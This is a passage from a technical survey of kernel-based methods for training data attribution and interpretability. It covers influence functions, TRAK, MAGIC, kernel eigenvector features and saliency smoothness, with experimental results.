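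Σⱼ ∇ℒⱼ(θ) = ε ∇ℒᵢ(θ).

Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H dθ/dε = ∇ℒᵢ(θ*), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Extrapolating to ε = 1, which removes the example, yields

f₋ᵢ(x) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇ℒᵢ(θ*).

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, and that training may stop before it reaches a minimum. In neural networks, H may not have an inverse. Practitioners therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, computed as if the network were linear in its parameters, and add a damping constant ρ to the diagonal.

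For the squared loss, the Gauss–Newton matrix is JᵀJ, where J has one gradient per training example as its rows. The empirical kernel's Gram matrix is JJᵀ, made from the same gradients. Working through the algebra, one finds that removing example i lowers the output by approximately

hᵢ(x) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

with hᵢ calculated from the empirical kernel at the trained weights. This is the leave-one-out formula without its denominator. In the two-example case with ρ = 1, both leverages are 0.63, so the influence function gives only 37% of the true effect. With many examples and enough damping, most leverages are small and the two formulas nearly agree. But if a network fits every label exactly under the squared loss, all its errors are zero, and so is every influence score.

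### TRAK, step by step

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method for large classifiers. The name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel". The after kernel is the empirical kernel at the end of training.

TRAK first linearizes the trained network. It defines the network's output as f = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−f)), the loss of logistic regression. It then replaces f with its first-order expansion around the trained weights. The result is a logistic regression problem in which each example's input is replaced by the gradient of f with respect to the weights.

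Each of these gradients has one entry per network parameter, possibly billions. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to k numbers while approximately preserving inner products. At k = 4,000, the error in the cosine similarity of two gradients has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The projection also acts as regularization, so TRAK needs no separate damping constant.

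The third step solves the reduced problem. Let φᵢ be the projected gradient of training example i, and Φ the matrix with these vectors as its rows. The score of example i for a prediction at x is

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ).

Like the influence function, this is a similarity multiplied by the network's remaining error on the example. Park and colleagues started from an exact Newton step for logistic regression, which also contains the leverage denominator and a weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for each example. They dropped both because neither made much difference in experiments.

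Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts can make different predictions, and that difference doesn't come from the training examples. TRAK therefore trains several networks on random subsets of the data and averages the similarity factors and the error factors separately before multiplying them. Finally, it shrinks all scores toward zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on only a few examples.

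Park and colleagues motivate the first step partly with an observation from work on the empirical NTK, that regression with this kernel approximates the trained network well. They cite that work as a sign that linearization can be fairly accurate in networks with many parameters. But they also note that the single-network score follows from the influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix, a derivation that does not involve width.

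### Scoring attributions by retraining

Park and colleagues test an attribution method by checking whether its scores predict the results of retraining. A list of plausible-looking training images is weak evidence for a method, since two images can look alike without one affecting the prediction for the other. They draw 100 random halves of the training set, train five networks on each and average the five outputs on a test example. The method's prediction for each half is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples.

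On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached a rank correlation of 0.355 with 100 networks and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from only five training runs. The higher figure corresponds to about an eighth of the variance in the ranks, so most of the variation between retrained networks remained unexplained. Earlier gradient-based methods did considerably worse. Datamodels, which fit the scores directly to the outputs of retrained networks, can do about as well as TRAK or better, but may require tens of thousands of training runs.

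Scores also improved with longer training. In a version with k = 1,000, the LDS was 0.100 for networks trained for one epoch and 0.308 for those trained for 25. This fits the earlier evidence that a network's kernel adapts to the data during training, although the error factor 1 − pᵢ also changes.

Another test removes only the examples with the highest scores. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the language model mT5 on short texts that state facts, then tried to find the texts from which it had learned particular facts. A plain text search was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that state a fact. But when they removed the texts with the highest TRAK scores and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 34%. It fell by 10% when they instead removed the texts the search had found, and by 12% when they removed the texts that state the facts. The model may have learned from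 the form of a sentence, so that "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it answer a question about Korea.

### A kernel model in place of the network

TRAK leaves the network in place and estimates the effect of changing its data. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, replace the network with a kernel model and explain that model instead. They use the trace kernel, the sum of the separate outputs' kernels, and divide it by the lengths of the gradients so that an input's similarity to itself is always 1. The kernel model's output for class c is

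Σᵢ W꜀ᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b꜀,

where training on the same labels as the network sets the weights W꜀ᵢ and the constant b꜀. Each example receives its term in the sum plus an equal share of b꜀.

The product of such a weight and a similarity is a generalized representer, and many attribution methods use this form. An older version, representer points, measures similarity using only the activations of the last hidden layer.

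Engel and colleagues measure how closely the kernel model follows the network by comparing the probabilities that the two give to the correct class on test inputs. They use Kendall's τ, which is the share of input pairs that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 over eight combinations of network and dataset, so the two models ordered 85% to 94% of pairs the same way. The table compares kernels for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a language model, on classifying sentences as grammatical or not.

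| Kernel | τ, ResNet-18 | τ, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Trace kernel | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| Trace kernel, projected to 10,240 dimensions | 0.737 | 0.800 |
| Trace kernel without division by length | 0.658 | 0.5 |
| Pseudo-NTK, projected | 0.407 | 0.72 |
| Last hidden layer only | 0.630 | 0.52 |

For ResNet-18, all five kernel models came within about half a percentage point of the network's accuracy, although τ varied from 0.41 to 0.78. The kernels' ranking depends on the measure. For BERT, the kernel of the last hidden layer had one of the lowest values of τ but best matched which inputs the network misclassified and how. Projection made little difference to τ for the trace kernel but cut the computation time for ResNet-18 from 389 hours to about one.

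Engel and colleagues also put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and relabeled them all as one class. They flagged a test image as manipulated if at least three of the five training images most similar to it had the square. With the trace kernel, they found every manipulated image with almost no false alarms. The version without division by length did just as well, even though its τ was only 0.34 on clean images and 0.13 on manipulated ones. A kernel can therefore find related training examples well even when its predictions do not follow the network's.

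In the kernel models, no small group of examples dominated a prediction, so Engel and colleagues warn that showing only the top few can mislead. TRAK sets small scores to zero, which relies on the opposite assumption. The two views may be compatible, because an example's term in the sum is not the same quantity as the effect of removing that example, as the two-example case showed. Dividing by the gradients' lengths also spreads the terms more evenly. Engel and colleagues did not test their attributions by retraining.

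### Can attention reach the kernel regime?

According to Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, TRAK and similar methods assume that a network is close to the kernel regime, and attention makes this impossible in practice. Their model replaces each input x with

Σₖ (x · xₖ) xₖ,

a sum over the entire training set, rescales the result to length one and passes it to a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If G is the table of inner products between the original inputs, the table for the new inputs before rescaling is G³. Let κ be the ratio of G's largest to its smallest positive eigenvalue. The attention step raises this ratio to κ³.

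Minoza and colleagues then use the matrix Bernstein inequality to bound the distance between the empirical kernel at width n and its limit. Requiring this bound to be a small fraction ε of the limit's smallest positive eigenvalue gives

n ≥ 4κ⁶ N ln N / ε².

For MNIST, κ is about 1,200 and N is 60,000, so κ⁶ N ln N is about 2 × 10²⁴. For CIFAR-10, κ is about 8,700, which gives about 2 × 10²⁹.

The attention in this model sums over training examples, whereas a transformer compares the tokens within one input and learns how to compare them. The sum equals (XᵀX)x, where the rows of X are the training inputs, so the attention step multiplies every input x by the same fixed matrix. The rest of the model is an ordinary ReLU network on the rescaled inputs, and the paper proves that its kernel still converges at infinite width. Minoza and colleagues extend the argument to learned projections at initialization,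 but the sum still runs over training examples.

The argument also depends on the stated width being necessary, but the Bernstein inequality shows only that it is sufficient for a small deviation. The deviation could also be small at lower widths. For an ordinary ReLU network, the paper gives a similar requirement with κ² in place of κ⁶, or about 10¹² neurons on MNIST. Yet it describes that network as approaching its limit at widths of up to 4,096. Zhu's formulas similarly required more than 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 data points.

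As the width grew from 16 to 4,096, the distance between the attention model's outputs and the kernel's predictions rose from 3.7 to 12.6 on CIFAR-10, while the ReLU network's distance fell from 246.2 to 56.9. These trends support the paper's claim, but the attention model was closer to its kernel's predictions at both widths. Minoza and colleagues also trained with Adam and, for ten classes, with cross-entropy. Kernel ridge regression minimizes squared error, so part of the distance may be unrelated to width.

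Their second finding is about how stable influence scores are. They calculate leave-one-out effects from the empirical kernel and select the 10% of training examples that help a prediction most. They then alter images slightly to mislead the network and measure the flip rate, which is the share of the selected examples whose influence changes sign. The table gives the flip rate for one of the three attacks they used.

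| | ReLU network | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| MNIST, two classes | 8.4% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 3.1% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 15.5% | 14.0% |

The paper reports two to nine times more flips with attention, but the difference disappears for CIFAR-10 with two classes. Training on such altered images raised the ReLU network's flip rate on MNIST to 43.4%, so a high rate is not specific to attention. More importantly, a flip is not necessarily an error. The true effect of an example may change when the training data changes, and only retraining could show whether the new score is wrong.

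Transformers of practical size may well be outside the kernel regime, as other evidence in earlier sections suggests for many networks, but practitioners can argue that their methods don't require networks to be in it. TRAK linearizes around the trained weights, after the network has learned its features, and Minoza and colleagues themselves calculate influence from the empirical kernel because it is well defined at any width. The linear approximation only has to hold for the changes caused by removing some data.

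Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, measured the error of such an expansion around trained weights. The error averaged 1.0% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on modular arithmetic and about 0.5% in experiments on in-context learning. In a small classification problem where the approximation was accurate, influence functions had a correlation of 0.97 with leave-one-out retraining. These errors are small relative to the output, but removing one example may change the output by even less. Retraining from a new random start can also lead to distant weights, where the expansion provides little information. Retraining tests are therefore needed to check whether the method works for a given network.

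### Results in 2025 and 2026

Older influence functions were weak partly because they were computed inaccurately. Wang and colleagues introduced ASTRA, which computes the product of the inverse Gauss–Newton matrix and a gradient more accurately. A common approximation, EKFAC, treats the layers as independent and makes further simplifications for convolutions. ASTRA starts from EKFAC's answer and refines it over a few hundred steps. Its LDS was around 0.5 for single networks in many settings and often 0.6 when averaged over several. On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, averaging gave 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC.

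Much of the gain came from directions in which the loss curves only slightly, which correspond to the small eigenvalues of the empirical kernel. Leaving out these directions made the scores clearly worse. Stopping an ordinary iterative solver early has a similar effect, because J steps of size α act like an extra damping constant of 1/(αJ).

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight in the loss and differentiates the final prediction with respect to these weights through every step of training, without linearizing the network in its parameters. Unlike the path kernel's credits, this derivative includes how training on the other examples would make up for a missing one.

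Suppose a model has a single parameter, which is also its output, and trains from zero on two copies of an example with label 1. Under gradient flow with the squared loss, the output at t = 3 is 0.998. The path kernel attributes 0.499 to each copy, while MAGIC's derivative is 0.007. Training on one copy alone gives 0.950, so removing the other lowers the output by 0.047. The derivative underestimates this drop because removing half the data is a large change, but it is much closer than the path kernel's attribution.

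Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the random initialization and the order of the data, which the usual test lets vary, and ask how that particular training run would have ended with different data. This removes the random variation that no attribution can predict. The table shows the resulting correlations next to those from the usual test.

| Method | Network | Data removed | Random start | Correlation |
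|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 100 networks | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50% | Averaged | 0.36 |
| ASTRA, several networks | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50% | Averaged | 0.6 |
| Best earlier method | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | Fixed | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | Fixed | 0.96 |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, a language model | 1% | Fixed | 0.97 |

The first two rows are not directly comparable with the others, because the tests differ in how much data they remove and how they treat randomness. Even a single method's score depends on the set-up, and TRAK reached only 0.05 in Eichin and colleagues' comparison. In the test with a fixed start, following the actual course of training, without a kernel approximation, raised the score from 0.25 to 0.96. On Gemma-2B, the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

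MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the whole training run for each prediction, and each pass takes about as much compute as training. It also needs training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights have predictable effects, so standard training procedures sometimes need adjusting.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to explain many predictions. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can compute the scores for any weighted combination of predictions. They measure a limited number of well-chosen combinations, each with an additional forward pass, and use these to estimate the scores for every prediction. If the combinations capture 81% of the squared length of a prediction's score vector, the correlation with retraining should be about √0.81 = 0.9 times that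 of the full vector. On a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, each of their two algorithms outperformed the alternatives on the goal it was designed for, given the same number of passes.

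## Finding features in the kernel's eigenvectors

Interpretability researchers also want to know which properties of an input a network responds to, such as whether the next word should be a verb. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) looks for such features in the eigenvectors of the trained network's empirical kernel.

### From an eigenvector to a feature

An eigenvector e of the Gram matrix has one entry per input, so it assigns a number to every input, as a feature does. The kernel extends it to a new input x:

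e(x) = (1/λ) Σᵢ Θ*(x, xᵢ) eᵢ.

On the inputs that make up the matrix, this formula returns the original entries, because Θ*e = λe. With unit eigenvectors e₁, e₂, …, kernel regression becomes

f(x) = Σₖ (eₖ · y) eₖ(x).

Each prediction is then a sum of features, each weighted by how much of it the labels contain. In the earlier example with training inputs at 0° and 60°, the shared pattern (1, 1) extends to 0.30 at −60°, and the difference pattern (1, −1) extends to 0.945. The labels contain half of each, so the prediction is 0.62, the same as before.

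That example uses the infinite-width kernel. For a trained network, the method relies on the conjecture that regression with the after-training kernel reproduces the network. Lin says there is no general understanding yet of when the conjecture holds.

Lin focuses on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, arguing that if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, their eigenvectors should contain most of the information about how the model computes its outputs. The regression formula does not guarantee this, because the weights eₖ · y do not depend on the eigenvalues. An eigenvector orthogonal to the labels contributes nothing, even if its eigenvalue is large. Support for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments on networks whose features are already known.

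### Addition modulo 29

One such network learns to add two numbers a and b modulo 29. It has 512 hidden neurons that square their inputs, and no biases. Its input is two lists of 29 entries, each with a single 1 that marks the value of a or b. Lin trained it on 70% of the 841 possible pairs, and it grokked at around epoch 90.

The algorithm it learns is known from earlier work. Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b of the same frequency, such as cos(2πka/29) + cos(2πkb/29). Squaring the sum produces waves in a + b and a − b, because

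2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The output layer combines the waves in a + b so that they peak at the correct answer, while the waves in a − b cancel.

After training, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply at two places, which marked off two blocks of 56 eigenvectors each. One block matched the waves in a and in b, and the other matched the waves in a + b and a − b. There are 14 distinct nonzero frequencies modulo 29, each with a cosine and a sine, so each of these four variables has 28 waves, and two variables account for the 56 eigenvectors in a block.

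The overlap between a block and a family is the sum of the squared inner products between the block's eigenvectors and the family's waves, all scaled to length one. It is 28 if the block contains the whole family. A random block would have an overlap of about 28 × 56/841 = 1.9. Lin found overlaps of about 27.5 for the single-input block and 26.5 for the sum-and-difference block, compared with about 1.8 for a control.

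The single-input block is weaker evidence than its score suggests, because it exists before training. Lin traces this to the inner product x · x′ in the kernel, which is zero unless two pairs share a number. One can go further and calculate the eigenvalues. At infinite width, the initial kernel for one output is, up to scaling and an added constant, (x · x′)². This equals 4 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share one number in the same position, and 0 otherwise. Apart from the constant function, it has only two eigenvalues:

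- 31, for the 56 dimensions of functions that depend on a alone or b alone
- 2, for the other 784 dimensions.

The larger eigenvalue belongs to every function of a single input, whether or not it is a wave. A feature such as "a equals 3", minus its average, would match the block just as well. The overlap of 27.5 therefore does not show that the network uses waves.

The sum-and-difference block is better evidence. Its functions start out among the 784 dimensions with equal eigenvalues, so training must have separated them from the rest. The labels depend only on a + b, so the waves in a − b suggest that the kernel reflects a by-product of the squaring step as well as the task.

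This block also gives some insight into grokking. In an earlier version of the paper, the block's eigenvalues rose above the rest just as test accuracy jumped. Its eigenvectors, however, had begun to line up with the waves well before then and kept changing smoothly. ExPLAIND's study of grokking identified which layers mattered at each stage, whereas the eigenvectors indicate which functions the network was learning.

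Individual eigenvectors did not match individual waves. When the eigenvalues in a block are nearly equal, the eigenvectors can mix in almost any way. To separate the waves, Lin searched each block for the combinations of eigenvectors that change least between neighboring values, such as a = 3 and a = 4. The search assumes that the inputs lie on a circle, and Lin acknowledges that this assumption does not come from the kernel. For a network with unknown features, the method might yield only a space that contains them.

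### A transformer on modular addition

A one-layer transformer solves modular addition using only a few frequencies, which differ between training runs. This makes it a stricter test, because a block that contains all functions of a is no longer enough. Lin computed a separate kernel for each weight matrix from that matrix's gradients alone. In the main run, the leading eigenvectors reached overlaps of about 3.9 out of 4 with the waves at the frequencies the network used.

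The table shows four further runs with different random seeds. The control overlaps for these matrices were between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Frequencies used | Test accuracy | Weights into the hidden layer: waves in a and b | Output weights: waves in a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.82 of 4 | 3.94 of 4 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 7.34 of 8 | 6.41 of 8 |
| 3 | 91.9% | 4.63 of 6 | 4.26 of 6 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 5.45 of 8 | 4.36 of 8 |

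The match was closer in the more accurate networks. The less accurate ones may not have finished learning the algorithm in the fixed 4,000 epochs.

The kernel of a single weight matrix also has a simple structure. If the matrix acts at one position in the input, then for one output

Θ_W(x, x′) = (a(x) · a(x′)) × (g(x) · g(x′)),

where a(x) now stands for the activations that enter the matrix and g(x) for the gradient of the output with respect to the signals that leave it. For the output weights, g is the same for every input, so only the activations matter. The eigenvectors are then the same as those from principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations, which finds the directions in which they vary most, if one does not subtract the mean first. The overlap of 3.94 for the output weights could therefore have come from PCA, without any gradients.

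### Grammar in a language model

Lin compared the kernel with PCA on Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model from Google with 270 million parameters. The inputs were excerpts from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and the features were up to 14 grammatical properties, such as being a noun or being in the past tense. For each feature, Lin compared the best-matching kernel eigenvector with the best-matching principal component.

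The score is the probability that a random excerpt with the feature ranks above a random excerpt without it, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over three random draws of the excerpts, excluding the one in the paper's main text.

| Feature | Kernel eigenvector | Principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Noun | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Verb | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Plural | 0.83 | 0.79 |
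| Pronoun | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Third person | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Punctuation | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The kernel did better than PCA in 36 of 41 comparisons, by 0.03 on average. Since PCA uses only the activations, the gradients probably add some information about grammar, but not much.

PCA is also a weak baseline. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that it had already been outperformed by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Lin did not include sparse autoencoders in the comparison.

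Picking the best eigenvector also requires labels for the grammar of each excerpt. The scores therefore show that a matching eigenvector exists, but not that a researcher could have recognized it without labels. Lin partly addresses this by listing the 20 excerpts that rank highest on some of the eigenvectors. For one that matches infinitives, the next word is a verb in all 20 cases. But 15 of the excerpts end in "to", and the others end in phrases like "didn't" or "I can", so the eigenvector may respond to the words just before the verb instead of representing a more general grammatical category.

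### More features than neurons

The earlier version of the paper also tested a network that stores more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. The network compresses 50 artificial features into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstructs them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

When features are sparse, with each one zero in 90% of the examples, such a network can represent more features than it has hidden neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Lin tested this with 10 hidden neurons, along with two settings that have less overlap, one with denser features and the other with 40 neurons.

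In every setting, the eigenvalues dropped after the 50th. An earlier drop separated the features that the network could reconstruct from those it could not. The loss gave each feature 0.8 times the importance of the one before, and the theory implies a particular rescaling of the kernel to account for this. With that rescaling, mainly the most important features were visible in the eigenvectors. When Lin used a weaker rescaling, chosen from a range of values, the top eigenvectors matched the 50 features almost one to one.

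The network's outputs also make this task easier. Each output reconstructs one feature, and the eigenvectors have separate entries for each output, so the features are already labeled. A language model's internal features have no such labels.

### What a causal test would add

All these results are correlations between eigenvectors and known features. They do not show that the network uses a feature to produce its output.

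If J is the matrix of gradients with one row per input, and e is an eigenvector of the kernel JJᵀ with eigenvalue λ, then changing the parameters in the direction Jᵀe changes the outputs by JJᵀe = λe, to first order. This follows from the definition of the kernel and would be true of an untrained network too, so changing the parameters this way would not settle the question.

A more informative test would be to find the direction in a layer's activations that best predicts e(x), remove it while the network runs, and compare the damage with the damage from removing a random direction or a principal component. In the transformer with two frequencies, removing the waves of one frequency should leave the other intact. In Gemma, removing the past-tense direction should make past-tense verbs less likely and have little effect on other words. The circuit deletions in weight-sparse transformers were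 a test of this kind.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated Lin's result, though Lin found the same two blocks in networks that add modulo 19, 23 and 31. Greenspan and colleagues cite the work as a sign of progress, but Lin co-wrote that paper. The idea has some earlier support from two 2022 studies, by Loo and colleagues and by Tsilivis and Kempe, which visualized kernel eigenvectors as possible features in small image networks.

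### The smoothness of gradient explanations

Work on saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, also uses kernel theory. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, not the parameters. These maps often look grainy for ReLU networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues attribute much of the grain to the sharp bend in the ReLU (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, 2025).

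They begin by writing the trained network as a kernel expansion, whose gradient is

∇ₓf(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇ₓk(x, xᵢ).

A kernel with sharp bends gives a gradient with abrupt changes. To calculate how abrupt these changes are, we can replace the NTK with the Laplace kernel, e^(−‖x − x′‖), which has a similar shape.

This expansion is the step that requires a fixed kernel. The activation function largely determines how smooth k is at initialization, but if training changes k, its smoothness also depends on the data. The path kernel does not solve this problem, because the gradients of its input-dependent weights would add another term.

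The same paper smooths the ReLU by averaging it over Gaussian noise with variance 1/β. In an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, this has the same effect on the kernel as adding independent noise to each neuron's input. For inputs of length one, the correlation between a neuron's inputs on two images falls from u to u/(1 + 1/β). The ReLU kernel has its sharp bend at a correlation of 1, but with β = 0.9 the correlation never exceeds 0.47, so the bend disappears. The paper's proof adds β instead of 1/β, which would reverse the effect of changing β, but the corrected version agrees with the main experiments.

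Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks from ten random starts on each of several image datasets. The average spatial frequency of the saliency maps rose with β. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, it was almost half as high with β = 0.9 as with the ordinary ReLU. SmoothGrad, the common alternative, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, lowered the frequency by only about a quarter. It also explains a smoothed version of the network instead of the network itself.

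Smoother activations can reduce accuracy, and the comparison on Imagenette stopped training at 60% validation accuracy to keep the networks comparable. The prediction also failed for vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image. In these networks the GELU, a smooth activation, gave a slightly higher frequency than the ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers have a different kind of kernel. The results for convolutional networks were measured directly and do not depend on the theory, but the kernel explanation for them remains uncertain.

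### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues propose a research program based on renormalization, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale while keeping track of how much the discarded detail can matter. They want interpretability tools to come with a similar guarantee that changes in the discarded part of a network can alter some important behavior by at most a known amount. The paper contains no experiments.

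One version of the idea ranks the kernel's eigenvectors by eigenvalue and discards those below a cutoff. For kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel, one can derive a guarantee of this kind. Removing every eigenvector with an eigenvalue below λ_c changes the prediction at x by at most

√(λ_c Θ(x, x)) ‖y‖ / ρ,

where ρ is the ridge constant. Lowering the cutoff by a factor of 100 makes this bound ten times smaller. The bound holds for every possible input, including inputs chosen by an adversary.

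Only the step from this regression to the network needs a fixed kernel. In the infinite-width limit, the bound applies to the network's prediction averaged over random initializations. For an ordinary trained network, the bound would have to use the kernel after training and include the conjecture's unknown error.

Greenspan and colleagues cite a partial extension from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. If the kernel changes only slightly, the trained network is close to kernel regression with the average of the initial and final kernels. This extension covers networks just outside the lazy regime, but not those whose kernel changes substantially.

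They also warn that a component can look negligible at a coarse scale and still have a large effect on behavior. For example, in the network that adds modulo 29, a cutoff between the eigenvalues 31 and 2 at initialization would keep every function of a alone or b alone and discard every non-constant function of a + b, including the correct answer.
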